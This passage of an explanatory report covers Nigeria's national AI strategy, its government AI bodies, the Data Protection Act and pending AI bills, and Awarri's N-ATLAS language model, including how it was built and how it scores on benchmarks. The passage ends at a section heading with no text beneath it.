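# Nigeria's national AI strategy, the N-ATLAS language model and military drone strikes

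## The government's AI agencies, national strategy and international commitments

Nigeria is Africa's most populous country, with more than 220 million people and a median age of about 18. Since 2020 its federal government has opened a national centre for artificial intelligence (AI), written a national AI strategy, passed a data protection law and backed N-ATLAS, a language model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. The National Assembly, the federal parliament, is debating several AI bills. The military also flies armed drones. In December 2023 an army drone strike killed at least 85 civilians at Tudun Biri, a village in Kaduna State. The army attributed the strike to misread surveillance images.

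Civilian AI policy sits in another part of government, with one ministry and two bodies beneath it.

### The ministry, NITDA and NCAIR

The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy writes Nigeria's AI policy. Bosun Tijani became minister in August 2023 and still held the post on 3 November 2026, when *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) reported a speech in which he called private investment essential to turning the government's reforms into jobs.

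The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which sits under the ministry, develops and regulates information technology and carries out the ministry's policies. Its director-general, Kashifu Inuwa, called for a more inclusive approach to AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 (Ajasa, *UNGA 81*, 2026). Since February 2025, federal institutions have needed NITDA's approval to buy any AI-enabled system worth 10 million naira or more, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026), a survey by the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert and the non-profit AI Safety Nigeria. In March 2025, NITDA set itself targets of halving the time it takes to process documents and having 80% of its staff using AI tools within 18 months.

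NITDA set up the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR) in November 2020. The OECD's *National Centre for AI and Robotics* (2025) describes it as a centre for research on emerging technologies and their practical use in areas of national interest, with a digital fabrication workshop. Its remit also covers drones and networked devices, according to the first draft of the ministry's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). NCAIR's director, Olubunmi Ajala, is also Tijani's technical adviser.

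### From white paper to strategy

Tijani announced in a 2023 white paper that leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent around the world would help write a national strategy. From 15 to 18 April 2024, the ministry held a workshop where about 120 experts worked in groups on subjects such as infrastructure, ethics, talent and regulation. A draft followed in August 2024 (the 2024 draft). The ministry then took public comments and held expert reviews until January 2025.

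Tijani announced the strategy in Lagos on 15 April 2025, as Ozibo (2025) reported in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*. He did so at the unveiling of the Nigeria AI Collective, a network of companies, universities and civil society groups that would help carry the strategy out. The ministry published the final version (the 2025 strategy) as a "living document" five months later, on 19 September, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The period it covers had moved a year later, from 2024–2028 to 2025–2029.

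The research seems to have changed little between the draft and the published strategy. References 30 to 72 in NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* match citations in the draft almost one for one, and nearly all of them have an access date of 13 June 2024. Only one newer reference follows them. The evidence was therefore about fifteen months old at publication, which is a long time in this field. The strategy ends with a list of 151 contributors. Many are academics, but the list also includes staff of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, and several people from Awarri, the Lagos company that built N-ATLAS.

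In March 2026 Tijani said the strategy would soon go to the National Assembly. Buza and Taha, whose information runs to July 2026, class it as non-binding. They list bills before the Assembly on subjects such as AI regulators, digital health and copyright, but do not list the strategy.

### The five pillars

Both versions have the same five parts, or pillars: infrastructure, ecosystem, adoption, ethics and governance. The detail below comes from the 2024 draft.

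The ministry wants national high-performance computing centres that are open to researchers and start-ups. It also wants clusters of AI machines that draw less than half their power from the national grid, to avoid leaving households short of electricity. Tax breaks would be used to attract private builders. Nigeria was starting from a low base, with six data centres and an average download speed of about 35 megabits per second, compared with a global average of 93.

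The ecosystem pillar is mostly about skilled workers. The ministry would pay incentives to foreign specialists who came to work in Nigeria, and would open centres of excellence to train Nigerians and build AI tools for particular industries. Nigeria has also been losing technology workers to emigration, including 474 who moved to the United Kingdom on a single type of visa between 2014 and 2021.

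To spread the use of AI, the ministry would write a roadmap for each major industry, release more government data and create a national research and development fund, though the draft doesn't specify the fund's size. Nigeria spends about 0.2% of its economic output on research, compared with a global average of 2.2%.

The main ethics proposal is an expert group from universities, industry, government and civil society that would advise on principles and oversee how developers apply them. A standard assessment would test AI projects for ethical problems before deployment. The ministry suggested "decoloniality" and solidarity as Nigerian principles, alongside the usual transparency and accountability.

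An independent regulator would oversee AI, enforcing ethical standards, mediating disputes and reviewing particular uses. This is the most ambitious proposal in the document but one of the least detailed. The ministry did not specify what law would create the regulator or what penalties it could impose.

None of these measures concerns the armed forces. The OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), a fairly full summary of the 2025 strategy, lists agriculture, healthcare, education, finance and public services as the sectors for AI adoption. Defence appears in neither this summary nor Buza and Taha's account of the strategy. Security agencies are making their own plans. *Nigeria to Use AI in Intelligence Overhaul* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the government announced in November 2026 that it would expand the use of AI and drones in national intelligence work, with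 humans checking what the AI produces.

The strategy's best-known target is to give AI-related skills to at least 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35, half of them women. The ministry aims to cut unemployment by five percentage points as a result. By the draft's age figures, roughly 28% of Nigerians, or some 60 million people, are between 15 and 29. Even if only half of them work or want to, the target means training more than 20 million. How hard that would be depends on what counts as a skill, which the draft does not define. Buza and Taha describe the aim as "foundational" competence, which suggests a low bar.

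### An implementation plan with no text

The "Implementation Plan" on page 44 of the 2024 draft consists of four headings with no text beneath them: governance structure and coordination, milestones and timelines, monitoring and evaluation, and resource allocation and funding. The foreword is also blank, so the plan may be missing only because the document was unfinished. But the April workshop's official title included the implementation plan, and the draft's introduction calls for measurable objectives and investment targets. Four months after the workshop, the ministry had listed many things to do but had not stated who would do them, by when, or with what money.

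The ministry seems to have settled some of this later. In the OECD's entry on the 2025 strategy, submitted in April 2026, Nigeria's contact point reported that a mechanism exists to monitor implementation and that an evaluation is planned but has not yet been done. Buza and Taha count 34 implementation strategies in the text, spread across government, industry, academia and civil society.

Funding seems to be the weaker point. Two months after publication, *Funding gap threatens Nigeria's AI growth despite strong implementation* (Ozibo, 2025) summarised an outside assessment, the *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* report, which praised Nigeria for getting AI projects under way but faulted the strategy for its lack of dedicated funding. The ministry had anticipated this risk in 2024, when it rated a funding shortfall as moderately likely and high in impact. It proposed seeking more public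 and private money, ranking projects by cost-effectiveness and trying "innovative financing mechanisms".

### How the draft treats risk

That rating comes from a table of six risks that could make the strategy itself fail. Besides money, they are a shortage of skilled staff, public distrust over ethics, data breaches, slow uptake by business and the speed of technical change. Only public distrust gets the top rating, "extreme". The table lists remedies for every risk.

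In a separate, much longer list, the ministry names 25 dangers of AI in general, from job losses and privacy to an "AI arms race" and "existential risks", and scores each from nought to five for probability and impact. An AI arms race usually means states or companies competing to build more powerful systems, including weapons, and taking less care in order to stay ahead. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Both are unusual in the AI strategy of a middle-income country whose main concerns are skills and electricity, but one shouldn't read too much into their inclusion, because the risk chapter neither explains the terms nor sets out a response to either. The surrounding pages draw on catalogues of AI risk from the consultancies PwC, KPMG and McKinsey, and the list appears to combine them.

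The ministry took its method from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a voluntary guide with four steps: assign responsibility for risk, map where a system could cause harm, measure the harm and manage it. The promised governance measures include a Nigerian version of the framework.

### What has begun

In April 2026 NCAIR published *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation*, a review of the strategy's first two years. It reports 700,000 Nigerians reached by AI training, $1.85 billion in investment commitments and more than 120 active AI start-ups. Nigeria rose from 103rd in 2023 to 72nd in 2025 on the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of how ready governments are for AI.

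Tijani cautions in the foreword that not everything in the compilation should be counted as a result of the strategy, and some entries plainly cannot be. The Three Million Technical Talent programme, which accounts for 135,000 of the trainees, started in November 2023, before the workshop. NCAIR lists research grants to 45 researchers and start-ups, but the ministry had already reported the same grants as past work in the 2024 draft.

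The totals also exceed the sum of the items listed under them. Training programmes with a stated headcount add up to about 536,000 people, including 350,000 from a single Microsoft scheme. Only three data centre projects, all private, have a stated price: Kasi Cloud at $250 million, MTN at $235 million and Equinix at $22 million. These add up to $507 million, while the headline figure for data centres is more than $1.6 billion. The document is also a self-assessment. Ajala led the technical editing, and Olubayo Adekanmbi, who led on content, founded Data Science Nigeria, a training and research organisation whose courses and prizes account for many of the entries.

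Still, the government has committed some money to its plans. According to NCAIR, it has put more than 30 billion naira into university centres that turn research into products, a scheme it runs with the UN Development Programme. It has announced 12 billion naira for six research clusters, with room for up to 36 professors and more than 200 researchers. The government and Google also opened a 100 million naira fund for ten start-ups. Foreign donors pay for much of the rest. The Gates Foundation is a partner in a $7.5 million fund to bring local AI tools into wider use, Google's charitable arm has committed 3 billion naira to skills and online safety, and the philanthropic group Luminate gave $1.5 million to start the Nigeria AI Collective.

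Progress across the five pillars has been uneven. Training, grants and private data centres have advanced, but NCAIR's compilation has no entry for a national computing centre, the ethics expert group or the independent regulator. Buza and Taha still describe the ethics group as a plan in August 2026, and creating a regulator would require passing one of the bills now before the Assembly. The closest item to oversight on NCAIR's list is a draft code of practice from NITDA. In TechCabal's *Why Nigeria's AI future depends on politics, not just policy* (October 2025), a critic named Olagunju credited Tijani with raising awareness and starting projects, but feared the projects would remain isolated successes without a governing structure.

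### The National AI Trust

Tijani has proposed a new institution, the National AI Trust. He presented his vision for it in June 2026 at a two-day meeting hosted by Warwick Business School in London. *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (Whitehead, 2026) relays a description of the trust as the first institution of its kind in the world.

The ministry had already announced on 4 February 2025 that the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, had approved a Trust of 10 AI experts and ministers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*. NCAIR listed the Trust as already established among the achievements of the strategy's first two years, but Digital Policy Alert now gives its status as "under deliberation". Most likely, the cabinet formally approved the Trust and the ministry is still working out what it should be.

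NCAIR says the Trust's purpose is to give strategic guidance on AI development and to keep investments coordinated and in line with national priorities. That makes it an advisory body and a poor substitute for the regulator in the strategy, since NCAIR's description gives it no power to inspect an AI system or order anyone to stop using one. Tijani presents the Trust as one half of a foundation for AI and fibre-optic cable as the other. He is trying to raise $2 billion for Project BRIDGE, a plan to lay 90,000 kilometres of cable across the country.

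### Commitments abroad

Nigeria has regularly signed international AI declarations. In November 2023, it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first global summit on AI safety, in the United Kingdom. The signatories agreed to cooperate on safety research, share information and work together to identify risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The declaration has no enforcement mechanism. Nigeria has no developer of frontier models to restrain, so signing required little of it and let it take part in the discussion. The ministry cites the declaration in the 2025 strategy.

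At about the same time, Nigeria joined a US-led coalition of some 18 countries committed to making AI "secure by design", according to the ministry's 2024 draft. Under this principle, developers should protect a system against attack from the first stage of its design, rather than patch it after release.

Nigeria made more specific commitments at the follow-up summits. Buza and Taha report that at Seoul in May 2024, Nigeria and 27 other jurisdictions agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons or that evades human oversight. The Paris summit in February 2025 put more emphasis on access than on danger. Nigeria signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and was one of ten founding signatories of a charter on AI in the public interest. At the India summit in February 2026, the Nigeria AI Collective ran a pavilion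 and a meeting for Nigerians in the field.

Two Nigerians, Ajala and Adekanmbi, also took part in the international advisory process for the *International AI Safety Report*, a review, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the scientific evidence on AI risks.

The main reference point within Africa is the African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024, which sets a common direction for member states on skills, innovation and regulation but leaves law-making to them. Nigeria has a seat on the 15-member Africa AI Council, which grew out of a continental declaration in April 2025. In January 2026, the West African bloc ECOWAS resolved to write a regional AI governance framework covering biased algorithms, lost jobs and disinformation.

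Some of the bilateral agreements are more concrete. A memorandum with Denmark on digitalisation and AI comes with €12 million of investment. In November 2025 Nigeria and Sierra Leone agreed to work together to research AI, train specialists and adapt AI models to local use. Buza and Taha call this the first bilateral agreement to name local adaptation as a goal.

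## The Data Protection Act, the AI bills and the campaign for regulation

Nigeria has no statute written for AI. People whose details pass through AI tools have to rely on data protection law, as the law firm Templars noted in *Legal Boundaries of AI Driven Recruitment in Nigeria* (2025). The main law is the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), which dates from June of that year. It set up an independent regulator, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC, or the Commission), and covers both local and foreign companies that process the data of people in Nigeria. It does not cover AI that uses no personal data, such as software that spots disease in photographs of cassava leaves.

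### What the Act requires of an AI system

A controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, needs a lawful basis for using it. Without the person's consent, the processing must be necessary for a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task or the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party. A company training a model on social media posts would most likely rely on legitimate interests, because asking millions of strangers for consent is impractical. But that basis fails if people would not reasonably have expected the use, and someone who posted a complaint about a bank in 2019 probably did not expect the post to be used to train a chatbot.

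The controller must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment covers the planned processing and its purpose, whether it is necessary and proportionate, the risks to the people concerned and the safeguards that would help. If the risk is still high, the controller must consult the Commission before starting. Section 28 does not require anyone to publish the assessment, so outsiders may never see it.

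Section 37 is the rule most directly relevant to AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a written law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has consented. Even then, the controller must provide safeguards, including human intervention and a way to contest the decision. The section sets no minimum for human involvement, so a company could argue that its decisions are not "solely" automated if an employee clicks "confirm" on hundreds of computer recommendations a day.

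A Nigerian business that sends customer records to an AI model on foreign servers is also transferring data abroad. It may do this if a law, contract or similar instrument protects the data about as well as the Act does. Otherwise, it needs another ground, such as the customer's informed consent or a contract that requires the transfer, and it must keep a record of the ground it used.

The Commission can order an offender to stop processing, pay compensation and account for its profits. It can also impose a penalty of up to 2% of the previous year's gross revenue or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The fixed sum is 10 million naira for organisations "of major importance", which have to register with the Commission, and 2 million naira for the rest. The distinction affects the maximum penalty only for organisations with revenue below 500 million naira. Disobeying a compliance order is a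 crime that carries a fine, up to a year in prison, or both.

The Commission's implementation directive, the *NDP Act GAID 2025* (2025), adds some detail on AI in two articles on "emerging technologies". It came into force on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Organisations that use AI on personal data, or intend to, must set technical and organisational limits for it that take account of the right in section 37. They file these limits with their compliance audit, according to Omaplex's *Critical Assessment Of The Nigerian Data Protection Act–General Application And Implementation Directive*. The filings should at least show the Commission who is using AI and for what.

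In June 2026 the Commission announced a review of the Act to deal with AI, robotics and big data, according to Olisa Agbakoba Legal, a Lagos law firm.

### Exemptions for the police and security agencies

Section 3 exempts public authorities from many of these duties when they process data to fight crime or as necessary for national security. They do not have to notify people, carry out an impact assessment or meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data. They must still have a lawful basis, follow general principles such as fairness, and report data breaches. The police could therefore introduce face recognition without first assessing the risks. The army could also store drone footage of villages without an assessment, though the Act does not regulate when a drone may fire.

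The drafting is odd because the exemption applies to Part V of the Act, but the rights of individuals are in Part VI. Read literally, the Act lets someone whom police software flags as a suspect keep the right to a human decision. In practice, a person who does not know about the software can do little with that right, and another law could authorise the automated decision anyway.

### A loan refused by software

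Suppose a trader in Kano applies for a loan on a phone app and the lender's software rejects her application within seconds. Under section 34, she can first ask the lender, as the data controller, for a copy of her data, the source of anything she did not supply herself, and confirmation that it uses automated decision-making. If her file contains someone else's unpaid debt, the lender must correct or delete the entry.

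She can then ask under section 37 for a person to look at her application. The lender will probably answer that automation was necessary for the contract, or that she agreed to it when she signed up. Either way, she should get human review, a chance to explain her circumstances and a way to contest the refusal. If the lender relies on consent, it must also prove that she gave it.

If the lender ignores her, she can use a form of complaint in the directive called a Standard Notice to Address Grievance. The lender must tell the Commission how it has decided to respond, according to Mondaq's *Highlights of the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive*. Without waiting for this, she can also sue the lender for any loss or complain to the Commission, which can investigate and order compensation.

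None of this entitles her to a loan, and she may never get a proper reason for the refusal. The lender must disclose the "significance and envisaged consequences" of automated decisions, but the Act, unlike European Union law, does not require meaningful information about the logic involved. Sections 34 and 37 set no deadline in days. The Act also does not require the lender to check whether its software rejects women, or people from one region, more often than equally reliable borrowers elsewhere. She would have trouble showing such a pattern from her own file.

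The Commission suspects that lenders disregard the rule. In allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026), the analyst Glory Chidera Madueke quotes the Commission's 2024 annual report, which called the lack of real human involvement "quite notorious in credit scoring". The Commission, which has the power to investigate such cases, also had a "strong suspicion" that many people had been refused benefits without learning the true reason.

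The largest lenders may also soon face closer financial supervision. On 10 November 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let the central bank designate major financial technology companies as systemically important, allAfrica reported. The bill would mainly address the risks a big company poses to the financial system, and would probably not help with the trader's complaint.

### The AI bills since 2023

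In 2023 the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Abbas Tajudeen, called for regulation of AI and robotics and offered to sponsor a bill, according to allAfrica. Several members had bills of their own. The strictest, from Sada Soli of Katsina State, would require anyone developing or deploying AI to register and obtain a licence, iAfrica reported. Taken literally, that requirement could apply to a school that sets up a chatbot.

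The House postponed the second reading of Soli's bill so that it could be combined with three others, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Reps step down bill on Artificial Intelligence regulation*. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill for an Act to Provide for Establishment of the National Institute* lists the combined version as "under deliberation". *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists two more bills that followed in 2025.

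| Bill | Start | Content | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Artificial Intelligence and Robotic Sciences (Establishment) Bill (HB 601) | October 2023 | Rules for AI and robotics, ethical standards, support for research | Part of the combined House bill |
| Bill to control the usage of AI technology (Sada Soli) | November 2023 | Registration, licensing and a National AI Council | Part of the combined House bill |
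| Bill to regulate the development, deployment and use of AI | 2024 | A framework for safe and ethical AI that also promotes growth | Apparently part of the combined House bill |
| Combined House bill (HBs 143, 601, 942 and 1810) | October 2024 | A national AI institute, controls on use and rules for developers | Under deliberation |
| National Artificial Intelligence Commission (Establishment) Bill | 2025 | A commission to oversee AI development | Introduced |
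| Nigeria Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill | 2025 | Digital sovereignty and compensation for data | Introduced |
| e-Governance Bill (proposed by the ministry) | 2024 | Electronic transactions, digital government and AI | Third reading in July 2026 |

### The e-Governance Bill

The National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill (the e-Governance Bill) has gone furthest. Most of it concerns electronic contracts, digital signatures and government services, and a single chapter covers AI. The details here come from the National Assembly's *National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, 2025* (2025), a text of 58 numbered pages that legislators have since amended. In July 2026 Senator Shuaib Salisu, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, described a 78-page document, so legislators may have added a good deal of material.

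The bill defines AI broadly enough to include ordinary statistical methods as well as chatbots, so the Kano lender's software would almost certainly count. Its duties fall on "artificial intelligence agents", meaning the people, companies and public bodies that develop, deploy or operate AI for use in Nigeria, wherever they are based. They would have to assess risks, guard against discrimination, keep records that an auditor could check, and give affected people clear information about a system's limits. They would also have to allow human oversight where a system could seriously affect people's rights. Unlike the Data Protection Act, the bill exempts neither the police nor the armed forces in its application clause or its AI chapter. Even so, a civilian technology agency seems very unlikely to inspect an army system just because those provisions don't exempt it.

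The weight of these duties would depend on risk, but the 2025 text does not list high-risk systems. It lets NITDA draw up risk classes later with the minister's approval. Techpoint Africa reported that the bill names credit scoring, hiring tools and medical diagnostics as high-risk, but the AI chapter of the 2025 text does not. According to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria plans to introduce AI regulations*, developers of high-risk systems would have to submit annual impact assessments. The 2025 text instead lets NITDA demand assessments and makes the minister responsible for the annual report. Salisu has spoken of "about four or five" categories, so the later amendments may have settled some of these points.

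NITDA would enforce the bill. It could inspect systems, require audits and suspend AI activities that pose imminent or serious risks. It is doubtful that NITDA would be a tough regulator, because the minister could give it binding policy directions and the minister's department promotes AI. NITDA also uses AI and runs the government's AI research centre. The 2025 strategy, by contrast, proposes an independent regulator.

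NITDA could fine those who break the AI rules up to 10 million naira or 2% of their previous year's gross revenue from Nigeria, whichever is higher. The Data Protection Act doesn't limit the calculation to Nigerian revenue, so a multinational could face a much larger maximum fine for misusing personal data than for breaking the AI rules. NITDA could also order offenders to pay compensation and account for their profits, and the courts could award damages separately.

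The bill also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a product for a limited time under relaxed rules. Priority would go to groups such as Nigerian start-ups and developers working on local problems. Participants would still have to meet basic obligations on safety, data protection and consumer rights.

The bill has missed two target dates. Press reports early in 2026 expected it to pass by the end of March. THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) reported Salisu's statement in July that the bill was at third reading and would become law within weeks. He said legislators had amended it again in 2026 to align it with the UN Convention against Cybercrime. The Senate then adjourned until September, as Ogundapo (2026) reported in *NASS Roundup*.

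The bill does not appear to have passed yet. News coverage up to November 2026 contains no report of a final vote or presidential signature. The Senate was completing other business by then, including the financial technology bill.

### The argument over regulation

In *Ambition without architecture*, Godwin Agaba Ochube (2026) predicted "immeasurable and escalating harm" if Nigeria continues without binding AI legislation. Madueke makes a more detailed case. The government launched GovGuide, an AI assistant for public services, in May 2026, and NITDA plans to use AI to process documents, draft regulations and coordinate work between departments. Nigeria has issued more than 100 million national identity numbers, and its social safety net has supported over eight million households. At that scale, one faulty system could affect millions of people before anyone corrected it.

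Madueke wants contracts that let officials inspect the AI they buy, public employees who know how to test it, and a clear answer on who oversees its use. She does not ask the government to stop using AI. A new law would provide only part of what she wants. Her best evidence, the Commission's remark about credit scoring, concerns a right Nigerians already have under section 37. If lenders have been ignoring that section since 2023, a second set of duties under a second regulator won't help much unless somebody enforces them.

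Most warnings about rigid rules come from lawyers and the technology press. Oluseyi Adisa, a co-founder of the law firm T&A Legal, told an AI summit in July 2026 that Nigeria must not import its framework "wholesale from another jurisdiction", allAfrica reported. Adisa wanted rules to be evidence-based and friendly to innovation, but also accountable. Techpoint Africa warned that start-ups that do not see themselves as AI companies could face heavy compliance work from the first day.

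The 2025 text partly meets this objection, because it adjusts duties to a company's technical and economic capacity as well as to risk. But its penalties can be proportionally heavier for small companies. The 10 million naira maximum is a fifth of annual revenue for a start-up that takes in 50 million naira, while a large bank would risk 2% of its revenue. Lawyers at Olisa Agbakoba Legal had already criticised a fixed 10 million naira fine in the earlier draft, according to Nairametrics' *Lawyers fault N10 million fine provision* (2024). The later AI chapter turned the fine into a maximum and added the revenue-based alternative, but this doesn't help the smallest companies. They also can't estimate their compliance costs until NITDA has written the risk classes.

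The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Adisa wants safeguards, Madueke wants the government to use AI well, and they differ mainly in which mistake worries them more. The consumer lending evidence supports Madueke, at least for decisions that can deny someone a loan or a benefit. Lighter regulation of a farming app would be easy to defend.

Civil-society groups have mainly asked to take part in the process. In January 2026 NiDO-Worldwide, an umbrella body for Nigerians abroad, welcomed the e-Governance Bill and called for continuing consultation with industry, universities, civil society and the diaspora, according to Quick News Africa's *NiDO-Worldwide hails FG’s move to establish comprehensive AI legal framework* (2026). AI Safety Nigeria has worked to document the rules through its survey with Digital Policy Alert. The 2025 text does not guarantee the consultation NiDO wants. Under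 it, NITDA "may" publish draft regulations and invite written comments but does not have to, even for the regulations that would decide which AI systems count as high-risk.

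## N-ATLAS: how the language model was built and how well it works

Awarri built N-ATLAS, and Tijani presented it in New York on 21 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It consists of a text model that answers questions and translates in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and four models that transcribe recorded speech.

A language model is trained on very large amounts of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it produces text by doing this repeatedly. Awarri built N-ATLAS by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This costs far less than building a model from scratch.

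### How Awarri built it

Awarri started from Llama-3 8B, a freely available model from the American company Meta with about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Awarri then trained it on about 392 million tokens, or word pieces, of instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers, according to the model card, *N-ATLaS-LLM*. The data had about 318,000 examples in English and 200,000 each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Meta had trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 38,000 times as many, so most of the model's general knowledge comes from Meta's training.

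Awarri may have used Llama 3.1, which handles more languages than the original Llama 3. The model card lists a maximum context length of 131,072 tokens, and its sample output includes a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Both fit Llama 3.1 better than Llama 3. If Awarri did use Llama 3.1, some of the improvement that testers later credited to Awarri was Meta's work.

Much of the training text was machine-translated or synthetic. Awarri took existing instruction sets from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, translated them with Google Translate and OpenAI's GPT models, and had people check and correct samples of the translations. It also generated synthetic examples from Nigerian news sites. The two sites it names, BBC Pidgin and Punch, publish in Nigerian Pidgin and English, so neither would have supplied natural Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. Awarri doesn't disclose how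 many examples native speakers wrote. If the number is small, N-ATLAS has largely learned Yoruba from the output of Google's and OpenAI's systems, including their mistakes.

Awarri collected speech data through LangEasy, a platform it built, on which thousands of Nigerians recorded themselves in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Efik, Ibibio and Pidgin, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people*. Many of the contributors came through the Three Million Technical Talent programme. Awarri's staff then cleaned, transcribed and labelled the recordings.

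The N-ATLAS text model cannot process sound. To let a farmer ask a question aloud in Hausa, a developer has to run the separate Hausa speech model and pass its transcript, including any mistakes, to the text model. A spoken reply would need a third model from another source. Launch coverage, such as THISDAY's *FMCIDE and Awarri Launch N-ATLAS, Multilingual Open-Source AI Model at UNGA80* (2025), called N-ATLAS "multimodal", a word that usually describes a single model that handles several media, such as text, sound and images.

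The release also covered fewer languages than planned. In 2024 Tijani promised five "low-resource" languages (those with little digital text) plus accented English, according to Nairametrics' *Awarri engages 500 3MTT fellows to build Nigeria's multilingual AI model* (2024). The five were Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo, Ibibio and Pidgin. Awarri released the first three in September 2025 and a Pidgin model soon afterwards. It has still not released Ibibio, although volunteers made recordings in the language.

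### Awarri's own ratings

Awarri asked people to score the text model's answers from 1 to 5.

| Language | Evaluations | Average | Accuracy | Bias and fairness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,662 | 4.21 | 4.23 | 3.18 | 4.09 |
| Hausa | 140 | 3.98 | 3.72 | 1.11 | 5.00 |
| Igbo | 296 | 3.87 | 3.92 | 4.01 | 3.84 |
| Yoruba | 542 | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 4.03 |

English accounts for 63% of the evaluations. Hausa has the fewest, although more than 94 million people speak it, according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a speech translation benchmark for Nigerian languages.

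The Hausa score of 1.11 for bias and fairness is alarming if taken at face value. But the same small set of evaluations gave a perfect 5.00 for usefulness, and raters are unlikely to have found every answer both ideal and badly biased. Some may have read the scale backwards, with 1 meaning "no bias". Awarri lists bias among the model's known problems but does not describe the raters, their instructions or the biases they found. The reported Yoruba average is also not the simple mean of the six separate Yoruba scores, five of which are higher than it.

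### The AfroBench-LITE test

In November 2025, the Hugging Face community article *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* independently compared N-ATLAS with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version of Llama that Meta had tuned to follow instructions. It used AfroBench-LITE, a cheaper-to-run selection from *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a large set of tests for language models in African languages. The comparison covered seven types of task: recognising what a user wants, sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematics and translation.

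These are the average scores out of 100 in the zero-shot setting, in which the model sees no worked examples before it answers.

| Language | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | N-ATLAS | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54.8 | 62.8 | 8.0 | 15% |
| Hausa | 28.9 | 44.1 | 15.2 | 53% |
| Igbo | 27.7 | 38.7 | 11.0 | 40% |
| Yoruba | 24.4 | 38.4 | 14.0 | 57% |

The gains are large for so little extra training. The Yoruba score rose by 14 points from 24.4, an increase of 57%, so the article's description of the Yoruba and Hausa scores as having "nearly doubled" is an exaggeration.

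About half of the Yoruba gain came from sorting news by topic, where the score rose from 23.7 to 64.9. The score for judging whether one sentence follows from another rose by only 2.8 points, and the score for general knowledge by 4.2. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the model's understanding of Yoruba far more than its reasoning or knowledge.

The averages leave out translation, which is scored on a separate scale, chrF, that measures how closely the character sequences in a translation match those in a human one. The score rose from 12.3 to 27.2 for English-to-Yoruba translation and from 26.0 to 49.6 for English-to-Hausa. Llama often got stuck repeating one phrase, while N-ATLAS usually produced readable sentences.

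Part of the improvement probably has little to do with language ability. On English reading comprehension, Llama scored 30.8 and N-ATLAS scored 68.4, while guessing among the four options would give 25. A model as good at English as Llama should do much better than 30.8, so it most likely had trouble with the test's format. Without this task, the average English gain falls from 8 points to about 2.

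### Why worked examples flatter N-ATLAS

The testers also tried few-shot prompting, putting a few solved examples (usually five) before each question. N-ATLAS then averaged 47.9 in Yoruba, double Llama's 24.0, but this is a poor comparison.

Much of the difference comes from intent classification, in which the model must match a request to one of about 40 purposes. Llama classified 70.3% of the English requests correctly without examples and 5.0% with five examples. Since it could still handle English, the longer prompt or the way the test scored 40 possible answers must have caused the drop. In Yoruba its score fell from 13.6% to 2.6%, which is about what guessing would produce. This task accounts for 38% of the few-shot gap in Yoruba. Llama also dropped from 20.0 to 9.0 on Yoruba mathematics.

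In few-shot tests, N-ATLAS recognised 57.4% of Yoruba requests and 70.0% of Hausa ones. That might be enough for a helpline that checks with callers before sending them to a department.

N-ATLAS's written answers need more caution. In one test problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 540 metres. N-ATLAS answered correctly in Yoruba. In Igbo it multiplied by seven days instead of three and answered 1,260. In Hausa it answered 180, which the testers marked wrong, but the Hausa version left out the number of sprints, so 180 was the correct answer to the question as written.

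A translation from Yoruba is more worrying. In the original, the speaker had received friendly replies to his emails, but N-ATLAS wrote that the authorities had "confirmed that I am not registered". The article treats the translation as preserving the core meaning, but the claim about registration is invented, and the fluent English gives the reader no reason to doubt it. Such an error could harm people at a clinic or a voter registration office.

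### Comparison with larger models

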